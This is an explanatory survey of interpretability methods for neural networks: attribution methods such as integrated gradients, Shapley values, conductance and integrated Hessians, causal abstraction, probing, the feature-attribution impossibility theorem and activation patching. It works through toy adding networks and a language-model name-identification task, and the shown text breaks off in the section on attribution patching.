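# Attribution methods and causal abstraction: explaining how neural networks compose intermediate representations

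## What it means to explain how a network composes representations

A neural network turns an input into an output by calculating intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, from earlier lists. Composition is the way the network combines earlier representations into a later one, for example two numbers into their sum. Training sets the weights that govern these calculations, so no programmer has written down what each representation stands for or why the network combines it with another.

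Two families of methods try to explain how a network composes representations. Attribution methods score how much each input, hidden unit, component or connection contributes to a chosen output. Causal abstraction starts from a small model that a person can read, with named variables such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and tests by experiment whether parts of the network play the same causal roles as those variables. Both apply to any kind of neural network, but much of the current work and vocabulary concerns large language models.

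### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers. In the simplest design, each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The resulting list is a hidden vector ("hidden" because it is neither the input nor the output), and each entry is the value of one hidden unit, or neuron.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the embedding. Every token position then has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. With x for the state of the stream, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as

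x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

leaving out a rescaling step that real models include. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. The attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to that token and to the ones before it, and adds a transformed, weighted mix of their vectors to the token's own stream. Heads therefore carry information from one word to another, and MLP blocks do not.

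Since the layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the embedding plus the output of every block so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. The stream can be hundreds of entries wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Because the final vector is a sum, we can ask how much of it came from a particular head.

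At the last step, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains logits as scores, or unnormalized probabilities, for which token comes next. If one token's logit is d higher than another's, the model gives the first token e^d times the probability of the second. A component is any part of the model whose output an experimenter can measure and replace, such as a head, an MLP block, or a single hidden unit.

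### Three questions about a small network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a network that anyone can check by hand. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 9 and adds them up, with hidden units

u1 = x1 + x2

u2 = x3 + x4

and output y = u1 + u2. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), u1 holds 3 + 4 = 7, u2 holds 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. A third hidden unit has only zero weights and always holds 0.

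One can ask which parts of this network matter, what information they carry, and how the network combines them. Even here, answering one of these questions does not answer the others. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), u1 and u2 each supply half the output, and the third unit supplies nothing. This input alone cannot show what u1 carries, because its value of 7 equals both x1 + x2 and x3 + x4. One has to vary the inputs to find that u1 follows x1 + x2. The network sums the first pair, sums the second pair, and then adds the two sums. A different network, with u1 = x1 + x3 and u2 = x2 + x4, would give the same output on every possible input, so the two could not be distinguished by testing inputs against outputs.

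Researchers also separate some of these questions in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with two tracks. In one, entrants looked for a circuit, a subset of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. In the other, they looked for where a model holds a named variable. Composition had no separate track, but it enters the first through the circuit's connections, which indicate what feeds into what, and the second through the causal model that contains the named variable.

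### Networks as causal systems

In the definition Geiger and colleagues used in 2021, a causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. The adding network is a causal model whose variables are x1 to x4, u1, u2 and y, and whose equations are the ones above. One variable causes another if, for some fixed setting of all the remaining variables, changing the first changes the second. So x1 causes u1 but not u2, and it affects y only through u1.

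An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the input is (3, 4, 5, 2) and we set u1 to 10, the output becomes 10 + 7 = 17, while x1 and x2 remain 3 and 4. Changing x1 from 3 to 6 would also raise u1 to 10, but the intervention sets u1 independently of its inputs, which separates the effect of u1 from any other effects x1 may have.

For experiments of this kind a neural network is an unusually good subject. Geiger and colleagues called networks "completely closed and controlled systems", by which they meant that the usual trouble of causal inference, factors that nobody can observe, does not arise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, draw the contrast with weather, brains and economies. Those too consist of very many small interacting variables, but in a network one can measure and set every one of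 them exactly. (This supposes access to the weights. Someone who can only send text to a commercial model can set the input and nothing else.)

Summarising what one finds is much harder. In one sense, the weights and equations already give a complete causal explanation of everything the network does. A post from the Stanford AI Lab says that one can walk through the operations step by step, but that doing so does not answer questions such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. A useful summary has to discard nearly all the detail and still correctly predict the effects of interventions. The units that are easiest to set are not always good variables for such a summary. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, as Zhang and colleagues explain, and a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts.

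### Behaviour, measure and comparison input

Before running any method, an analyst has to choose a behaviour, a way to measure it, and an input to compare with. These choices determine much of what the method can find.

A much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Researchers can explain how a model does a task only if the model can do it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that GPT-2 small (a 117-million-parameter language model released by OpenAI in 2019) answered 92% of such sentences correctly but none of the addition problems. There is therefore no point in searching GPT-2 small for a circuit that does addition.

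The usual measure for this task is a logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the task, reports an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it also reveals components that push against the correct answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues against relying instead on how often an intervention flips the model's answer. That count would miss an intervention that closes most of the gap without reversing it. However, the logit difference misses a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, for example because the sentence calls for a name at that point.

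The base input is the one the network is processing. A source input is a second input, whose internal values the experimenter substitutes for those on the base input. A baseline is the reference input against which some attribution methods measure contributions, often all zeros. In the adding network, the output is 0 on the all-zero baseline and 14 on (3, 4, 5, 2), so there are 14 units of output to divide among the four inputs.

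Copying u1 or u2 from a source run can change the output only if its value differs from the one in the base run. With (6, 4, 5, 2) as the source, u1 is 10 instead of 7, and copying it into the base run raises the output to 17. But u2 is 7 on both inputs, so copying it changes nothing, and someone who tried only this source might conclude that u2 doesn't affect the output. The source (4, 3, 5, 2) swaps the first two numbers of the base, so u1 is also 7 and appears to have no effect either.

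The same thing happens with sentences, less visibly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list ways to alter the sentence about John and Mary, together with what each alteration lets an analyst trace:

| First two names … giver | What has changed | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | nothing (base input) | |
| Mary and John … Mary | the answer is now John, still the second name | the identity of the indirect object, not its position |
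| John and Mary … Mary | the answer is now John, the first name | the identity and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Alice | no name occurs twice | features specific to the task, such as the repetition of a name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the names, and again none occurs twice | all the relevant components together |

Suppose a head detects that any name has occurred twice. If the analyst exchanges John and Mary throughout the sentence, one name still occurs twice, so the head's output stays the same and replacing it has no effect. If the analyst instead changes the giver to Alice, no name is repeated, the head's output changes, and replacing it can reveal the head's role. Mueller and colleagues make a related point in *MIB*. When the comparison replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from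 producing the right name. Because the comparison input "defines the task to a large extent", they fix the pairing of each sentence with its comparison in advance, so that different methods are tested on the same task.

An analyst can avoid choosing a source input by overwriting a component with zeros or with its average over many inputs, but this gives up control over which property of the prompt changes. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, wiping out a component that handles "The Colosseum is in" disturbs the model if the component matters for anything about the prompt, such as its being in English, concerning a landmark, or stating a location. Taking the value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest constant. The component also takes this value on a real input, whereas later layers may never encounter a vector of zeros in normal use.

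### What a probe can miss

Probing is an older way to find out what information a representation contains, and it involves no intervention. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's hidden vectors. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that information. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, connect the rise of probing with the first large pretrained language models of the late 2010s, which performed far better than their predecessors, though nobody could explain why. They add that researchers did not often test the resulting claims with causal methods.

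Geiger and colleagues built a second small network to show why the check matters. It adds three numbers, and its hidden units hold x1 + x2, x1 + x2 + x3, and x3. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe for x1 + x2 on the first unit will always be right, because the unit holds exactly that sum. But the unit's output weight is zero, so setting the unit to 100 leaves the output at 6. The network therefore doesn't compute its output by adding the first two numbers and then the third, although that is the natural explanation and a perfect probe appears to support it.

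That network is contrived, but the group saw a similar pattern in BERT, a pretrained language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With probes, the group could decode the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that it affected the answer at only a few. This difference remained after correcting for what a probe can learn by itself.

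Attribution does better than probing on the three-number network because it gives a unit with zero output weight a score of zero. On the four-number network, however, the attribution method integrated gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes on the way from baseline to input, gives u1 and u2 a score of 7 each. The equal scores can't be used to tell that the units draw on different inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this a limit on what one number can represent, not a flaw in the method, but they base a large claim for causal abstraction on it. They write that their method "also identifies the abstract causal structure along which representations are composed" and that it "encompasses and improves on correlational and attribution methods". In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) said more bluntly that probes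 and certain types of feature attribution will not really identify the mechanisms that researchers are looking for.

The claim depends heavily on what "identifies" means, because causal abstraction tests a structure that somebody has already proposed, at places in the network that somebody has already chosen. A large network has an enormous number of places to try. The Stanford AI Lab post, which presents the same group's work, says the group narrowed the search by using probes and attribution scores to decide which parts of the network to test. The argument from equal scores is also aimed at methods that give each unit a single number, and it is weaker against a method that scores the connections between units.

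## Scoring inputs and hidden units by their contribution

An attribution method explains one output of a network by dividing it among the inputs or hidden units that produced it. The simplest method uses the gradient, which contains a slope for each input. The slope is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the network that adds four numbers, every slope is 1, so the gradient alone gives all four inputs the same score. Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives scores of 3, 4, 5 and 2 on the input (3, 4, 5, 2), which add up to the output, 14. People who work with linear models routinely inspect the same products of coefficient and value.

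Gradient times input fails where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets a score of 0, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

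### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses the slopes at many points between the baseline and the input instead of the slope at the input alone. For a network F, an input x and a baseline b, the score of input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the slope for input i along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance that input i travels. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

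Exact IG scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and if the computed scores don't add up to about F(x) − F(b), the sum needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

Because of completeness, we can read each score as a share of the prediction. For one molecule in a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a protein, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms of one molecule had identical scores although their neighbours differed. This led them to a fault in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with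 those of atom pairs.

The baseline affects every score. If we measure the adding network from (1, 1, 1, 1) instead of from zero, the scores become 2, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 10. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image. An output near zero is not enough by itself. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can make the network's output for "elephant" zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the scores would include traces of it. For text they use embedding vectors of all zeros. No real text has such vectors, but they observed that training tends to give unimportant words short ones. Whatever the baseline, an input that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly 0, because its distance from the baseline is 0. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets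 a score of 0, even if the network relies on it.

Geiger and colleagues also work out a causal reading of IG in an appendix. A slope is the effect of raising one input by a tiny amount while holding the others fixed, divided by that amount. Raising an input in this way is an intervention, so an IG score is the average effect of very small interventions on one input, made at each point along the line and scaled by the distance from baseline to input. These interventions all start from points on a single line, along which the inputs change together in fixed proportion.

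Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, object that IG's score for one input depends on the values of the others. Their example is f = ab with the baseline (2, 2), where IG gives a score of about 3.5 to a on the input (3, 5) and about 51 on the input (3, 100). They consider this misleading, since only b has changed. But IG compares each input with the baseline, and the effect of raising a from 2 to 3 does depend on b. It adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100.

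Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose their own score, the average causal effect. To compute it, they set one input to a value, average the output over the other inputs, and subtract the average of such results over all values the input could take. If a and b both range evenly from 0 to 10, setting a to 3 gives an average output of 15, compared with 25 over all settings, so a = 3 scores −10 regardless of b. These scores do not add up to the output, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues see no reason why causal strengths should. Because the score describes the network over a range of inputs, IG is probably better suited to explaining why the network gave a particular output on a particular input.

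### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a network, the method starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting change in output. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages it over all possible orders. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, takes the training data as its baseline instead of a single input.

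IG and Shapley values can give different scores even for simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x1 is always the smaller input, so only x1 affects the output and IG gives it the full score of 1. Shapley values average over both orders of switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones. In either order, the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

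They also point out that Shapley values require a lot of computation. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be added in 10,000! orders, and a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network. The intermediate images, in which some pixels are real and others are black, may also look unlike anything in the training data. IG needs at most a few hundred points, each a faded version of the whole image.

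### From inputs to hidden units

IG, SHAP and plain gradients give the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this property, called implementation invariance, as essential. Some other methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, use their own rules to pass the output back through the layers, and they lack the property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the requirement by arguing that scores might otherwise carry information about the network's architecture.

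The adding network and the rival network that pairs x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 always have the same output, so IG gives the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2 in both. Input scores from any method with implementation invariance therefore cannot show which numbers the network adds first. Someone who wants to know how the network composes its representations needs that information, and getting it requires scoring the hidden units as well.

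Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend IG to hidden units with a score they call conductance. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum of products, one for each unit in a hidden layer: the slope of the output with respect to the unit, times the slope of the unit with respect to the input. Keeping only the product that belongs to unit u gives

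Cond_i^u = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u)(∂u/∂x_i) dα

This is the part of input i's score that flows through unit u. Summing it over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance, and the totals for all units in any one hidden layer again add up to F(x) − F(b).

In the adding network all the slopes are 0 or 1, so one can fill in the scores by hand. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2) with a baseline of zero, they are:

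| Hidden unit | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 = x1 + x2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| u2 = x3 + x4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| third unit (zero weights) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rival network: u1 = x1 + x3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| rival network: u2 = x2 + x4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues base their case against single numbers on the equal totals for u1 and u2. They are right that the totals are equal, but each total is a sum over the inputs, and the scores for individual inputs distinguish the units: u1 has (3, 4, 0, 0) and u2 has (0, 0, 5, 2). Applying IG with u1 as the output also gives (3, 4, 0, 0). These per-input scores show how the network is wired and distinguish it from its rival. Dhamdhere and colleagues had published the formula three years before the argument appeared.

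The recovery depends on the input. On (3, 0, 5, 2), the row for u1 is (3, 0, 0, 0) because x2 equals its baseline value, so the connection from x2 does not show up on this input alone. One has to collect rows for many inputs before concluding that a connection is absent.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether conductance identifies the units that matter in a large network. They used an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. For each of 100 images, they switched off the filters with the highest conductance, and the classifier changed its answer after 3.7 filters on average. It took more than 10 for only 3 images. When they instead switched off the top ten filters by internal influence, an earlier score that leaves out how the unit depends on the input, the answer changed for only 5 of the 100 images.

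A second test compared the scores with the effect of removing filters one at a time. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence, and 0.07 for the filter's plain activation. The simpler product of gradient and activation had the highest correlation, 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. Conductance did better in their third test, which used the top-scoring filters to train new classifiers. With five filters, its average accuracy over four tasks was 69%, against 57% for gradient times activation.

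They limited the study to 100 images partly because their implementation was slow. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) then proved that total conductance equals IG computed directly on the hidden layer, along the path the hidden values take as the input moves from the baseline. Standard software can calculate this quickly, and later work has applied it to other kinds of network, such as the search-ranking model in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024).

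Geiger and colleagues also applied IG to their BERT model, using pairs of sentences that differed in a single position. The vectors above that position had positive scores on average, as expected, since the words there decide the answer. Swapping internal values between inputs had the predicted effect at the places with large scores, so attribution and intervention gave matching results about where to look.

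### Equal scores for different functions

We can know which inputs a unit uses without knowing what it computes from them. Suppose one unit computes x1·x2 and another computes (x1² + x2²)/2. On the input (3, 3), both have the value 9. With a baseline of zero, both units have a slope of 3α for x1 at the point (3α, 3α). The slope averages 1.5 along the line from the baseline to the input, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives x1 a score of 4.5. By symmetry, x2 also scores 4.5. The Shapley values are 4.5 for each input in both units as well. However, if we set x1 to 1 and leave x2 at 3, the product falls to 3 and the other unit falls to 5.

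The two functions have the same values and slopes along the whole line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), so IG gives them the same scores. Their scores differ on an input such as (1, 3), where the product gives 1.5 and 1.5 and the other unit gives 0.5 and 4.5. Such a case is easy to find with two inputs and two candidate functions, but an analyst studying a real hidden unit does not have a list of candidates. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the interactions between the input features or the logic employed by the network".

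An interaction is present when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, measure it by applying IG to itself. The IG score of x1 is a function of all the inputs, so one can ask how much x2 contributes to that score. For two different inputs i and j, the result is

Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(b + αβ(x − b))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

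The second derivative in the integral measures how much the slope for x_i changes as x_j changes. The method is called integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For the product, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so the interaction is 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 2.25. For (x1² + x2²)/2, the second derivative is 0, so the interaction is also 0. Integrated Hessians can therefore distinguish the two units on the same input where IG could not.

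The product's scores still add up to 9, with two interaction terms of 2.25 (x1 with x2, and x2 with x1) and a term of 2.25 for each input with itself. Janizek and colleagues interpret an input's term with itself as its main effect, which is what remains after subtracting its interactions. This is a little odd for a product, since changing x1 alone from the baseline has no effect. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory, avoids this oddity. With two inputs, it equals the output with both switched on, minus the output with each switched on alone, plus the output with neither. This gives 9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 9 for the product and 9 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 0 = 0 for the other unit.

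Interactions between words often matter. Janizek and colleagues gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Scores for individual words would show that "bad" matters in both networks, but not that the networks differ in how "not" changes its effect.

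ReLU networks need an extra step because their outputs are piecewise linear. The second derivative is 0 on each linear piece, so the formula would give 0 for every interaction. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a close smooth approximation, without retraining the network. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead estimates second derivatives by averaging over small random changes to the input, which requires only ordinary gradients.

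A network can combine two inputs even when their interaction score is zero. The adding network combines x1 and x2 into u1, but their interaction is 0 because raising x1 has the same effect for every value of x2. Interaction scores detect only composition that goes beyond adding. Conductance shows that u1 uses both inputs, but would give the same row of scores if u1 multiplied the inputs in a way that happened to give the same slopes. An explanation of composition therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

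### Scoring phrases

Hierarchical attribution gives scores to groups of inputs, such as phrases, and to the larger groups that contain them. One such method, contextual decomposition, splits every hidden value in the network into two parts, one from a chosen phrase and one from everything else. Weighted sums can be split exactly, because the weighted sum of the whole equals the sum of the weighted parts. At the last layer, the part from the phrase is the phrase's score.

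Non-linear functions don't preserve sums, so the method needs a rule for dividing their output between the phrase and the rest of the input. Suppose a ReLU receives 2 from the phrase and −1 from the rest, for an output of ReLU(1) = 1. One rule gives the phrase what it would have produced alone, ReLU(2) = 2, and assigns the remaining −1 to the rest. Another averages the phrase's contribution over the two orders of adding the parts, as Shapley values do, and gives the phrase 1.5. The choice of rule affects every score in the layers above.

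A phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, and the difference indicates how the network combines the words. Repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that interact most strongly produces a tree, in which "not bad" might appear as one positive branch although both words are negative. Janizek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that contextual decomposition had been applied to ordinary, recurrent and convolutional networks, but that they saw no straightforward way to extend it to the attention layers of transformers.

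### What interaction scores cost

A network with d inputs has about d² pairs of inputs. For a full-size photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, *SmoothHess* puts d² at about 10¹⁰, and it describes this growth as a problem for all methods of its kind. Janizek and colleagues calculated that even a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each would take 1,000 hours. Their own method handled large inputs better because a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

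Groups larger than pairs are even harder to score, since 1,000 words contain over 166 million groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier methods for scoring Shapley-style interactions handle inputs of only about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that most interactions are close to zero and searching for the few that are not. It only needs to mask words and observe the output, so it works without access to the weights, and they tried it on GPT-4o mini, a commercial model.

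The search uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the outputs on all masked versions of an input as a list of interaction strengths. If f(S) is the output when only the features in the set S remain, the strength for a group T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where n is the number of features and |S∩T| counts the members of T that remain. Taking zero as the masked value in the earlier example, the product has the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 9 for neither input, x1 only, x2 only and both. The strength of the pair is (0 − 0 − 0 + 9)/4 = 2.25. The other unit has the outputs 0, 4.5, 4.5 and 9, and a strength of (0 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 9)/4 = 0.

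SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five among 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that strong interactions among several words usually come with strong interactions among smaller groups of the same words. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word from a strongly interacting group were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at learning functions with this property. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random maskings, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 interaction strengths were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned.

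Butler and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output on maskings that were not used to fit it. By this measure, ProxySPEX did roughly 15% to 25% better than scores for single features, which stopped improving even with more runs. The most runs they tested was 8n·log₂(n), which is 16,384 runs to explain one output for a 256-word review. IG would take at most a few hundred gradient calculations on the same review.

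The saving also depends on the pattern they observed. A function can have a strong interaction between two inputs and no effect from either one on its own. For the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, the formula above gives the pair a strength of −0.5 and each single input a strength of 0. Decision trees usually choose their first split by looking at one input at a time, so they can easily miss such an interaction. Butler and colleagues measured the pattern on 20 samples from the two tasks, and whether it holds for tasks that involve, say, parity or formal logic is an open question.

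The same procedure works on parts of a network if one masks them instead of words. Butler and colleagues removed attention heads from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered multiple-choice questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did.

### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

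Attribution methods are hard to test on real networks because nobody knows the right scores. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experiment they could think of would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the effects of unnatural inputs, so they argued instead from properties they required a method to have.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced a way to test attribution methods without knowing the correct attributions. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the attributions. This destroys what the network learned, so attributions that explain that learning should change. Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation was popular for its sharp images of the objects in a photograph, but those images hardly changed. A person looking at them could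 easily think the network had recognised the object, when the outlines came mostly from the photograph itself. In a companion test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The adding network illustrates the danger. A useless method that copies the input as its scores gives 3, 4, 5 and 2 on (3, 4, 5, 2), the same scores as IG. If the weights change so that u1 = 2·x1 − x2 and u2 = x3, the IG scores become 6, −4, 5 and 0, but the useless method still gives 3, 4, 5 and 2.

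Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a method's scores are right. IG responds correctly when the weights change, yet it gives the same scores for the product and for (x1² + x2²)/2. Janizek and colleagues report that integrated Hessians pass both tests, which rules out one serious defect but does not show that the interactions the method finds are correct.

### The impossibility theorem

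A more fundamental problem is that, even when IG and SHAP work as intended, a positive score doesn't in general mean that raising the feature will raise the output, nor does a score of zero mean that the output is independent of the feature. This follows from a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which PNAS published in 2024. People often make these inferences anyway. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

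A network with a single input is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and consider

A(x) = |x − 1| − 1

B(x) = 1 − |x − 1|

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and at the input. By completeness, the score of x is the difference between these values, so it is 0 for both functions. Yet near x = 2, raising x raises A and lowers B, so functions with the same score can behave differently near the input. C(x) = x − 2 is identical to A for every x above 1, but its score is 0 − (−2) = 2, so scores can also differ between functions that behave identically near the input.

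The theorem generalises this example to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires two conditions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. An all-zero baseline nearly always does so. Second, the class of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away, as A and B do. ReLU networks of at least moderate size meet this condition.

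Suppose an analyst wants to use only the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a decision rule by its worst-case chance of being right under each description, and they prove that the two chances add up to at most 1. A coin flip reaches this limit, with a chance of 1/2 under each description, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

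This is a worst-case result, but the evidence from simple functions and trained networks is also discouraging. For the functions ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets, where they treated every pixel as a feature.

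The theorem does not affect completeness, so an IG score is still a valid share of the difference between the output and the baseline output. If the model is linear, as the adding network is, the scores show what changing an input would do. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable, even though IG was designed to improve on it. The proof also covers only inference from the scores of a single example. It does not cover comparisons of scores across many inputs, which we used to separate the product from (x1² + x2²)/2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result only for input features, but hidden units probably have the same problem, because the layers above a hidden unit also form a function of many variables.

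Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature and running the model to learn how the change affects the output. They calculate how many runs this takes when the output cannot change faster than the feature does. If a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01, five runs at random values have a 92% chance of detecting the effect, with no false alarms if it doesn't exist. For ten features that may change together, they calculate that a chance of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

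## Scoring components and connections inside a language model

Changing something and rerunning the model, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for input features, also works for the parts inside a language model. Activation patching does this by giving one component the value that it has on a different input. An experimenter first runs the model on the base input, such as the sentence about John and Mary, and records the measure, here the logit difference. A second run, on the source input, stores the value of every component. In a third run, the experimenter processes the base input again but overwrites one component with its stored value. All later layers recalculate from there, and the resulting change in the measure is the component's indirect effect. With L for the measure and c for the component,

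IE(c) = L(base input, with c set to its source value) − L(base input)

The effect is indirect because the difference between the two inputs can reach the output only through c. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the first run and 1.5 in the third, the indirect effect is −2. Heimersheim and Nanda list several other names for the procedure, including causal tracing and resample ablation.

Each component needs its own third run, and researchers usually average over many pairs of inputs. This makes it infeasible to patch every neuron value separately in a large language model such as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion of these values for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

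### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces the third run with an estimate. Suppose everything in the base run stays fixed except the value of c. For small changes, the measure then follows a straight line whose slope is its gradient with respect to c:

L(c_source) ≈ L(c_base) + (c_source − c_base) · ∂L/∂c

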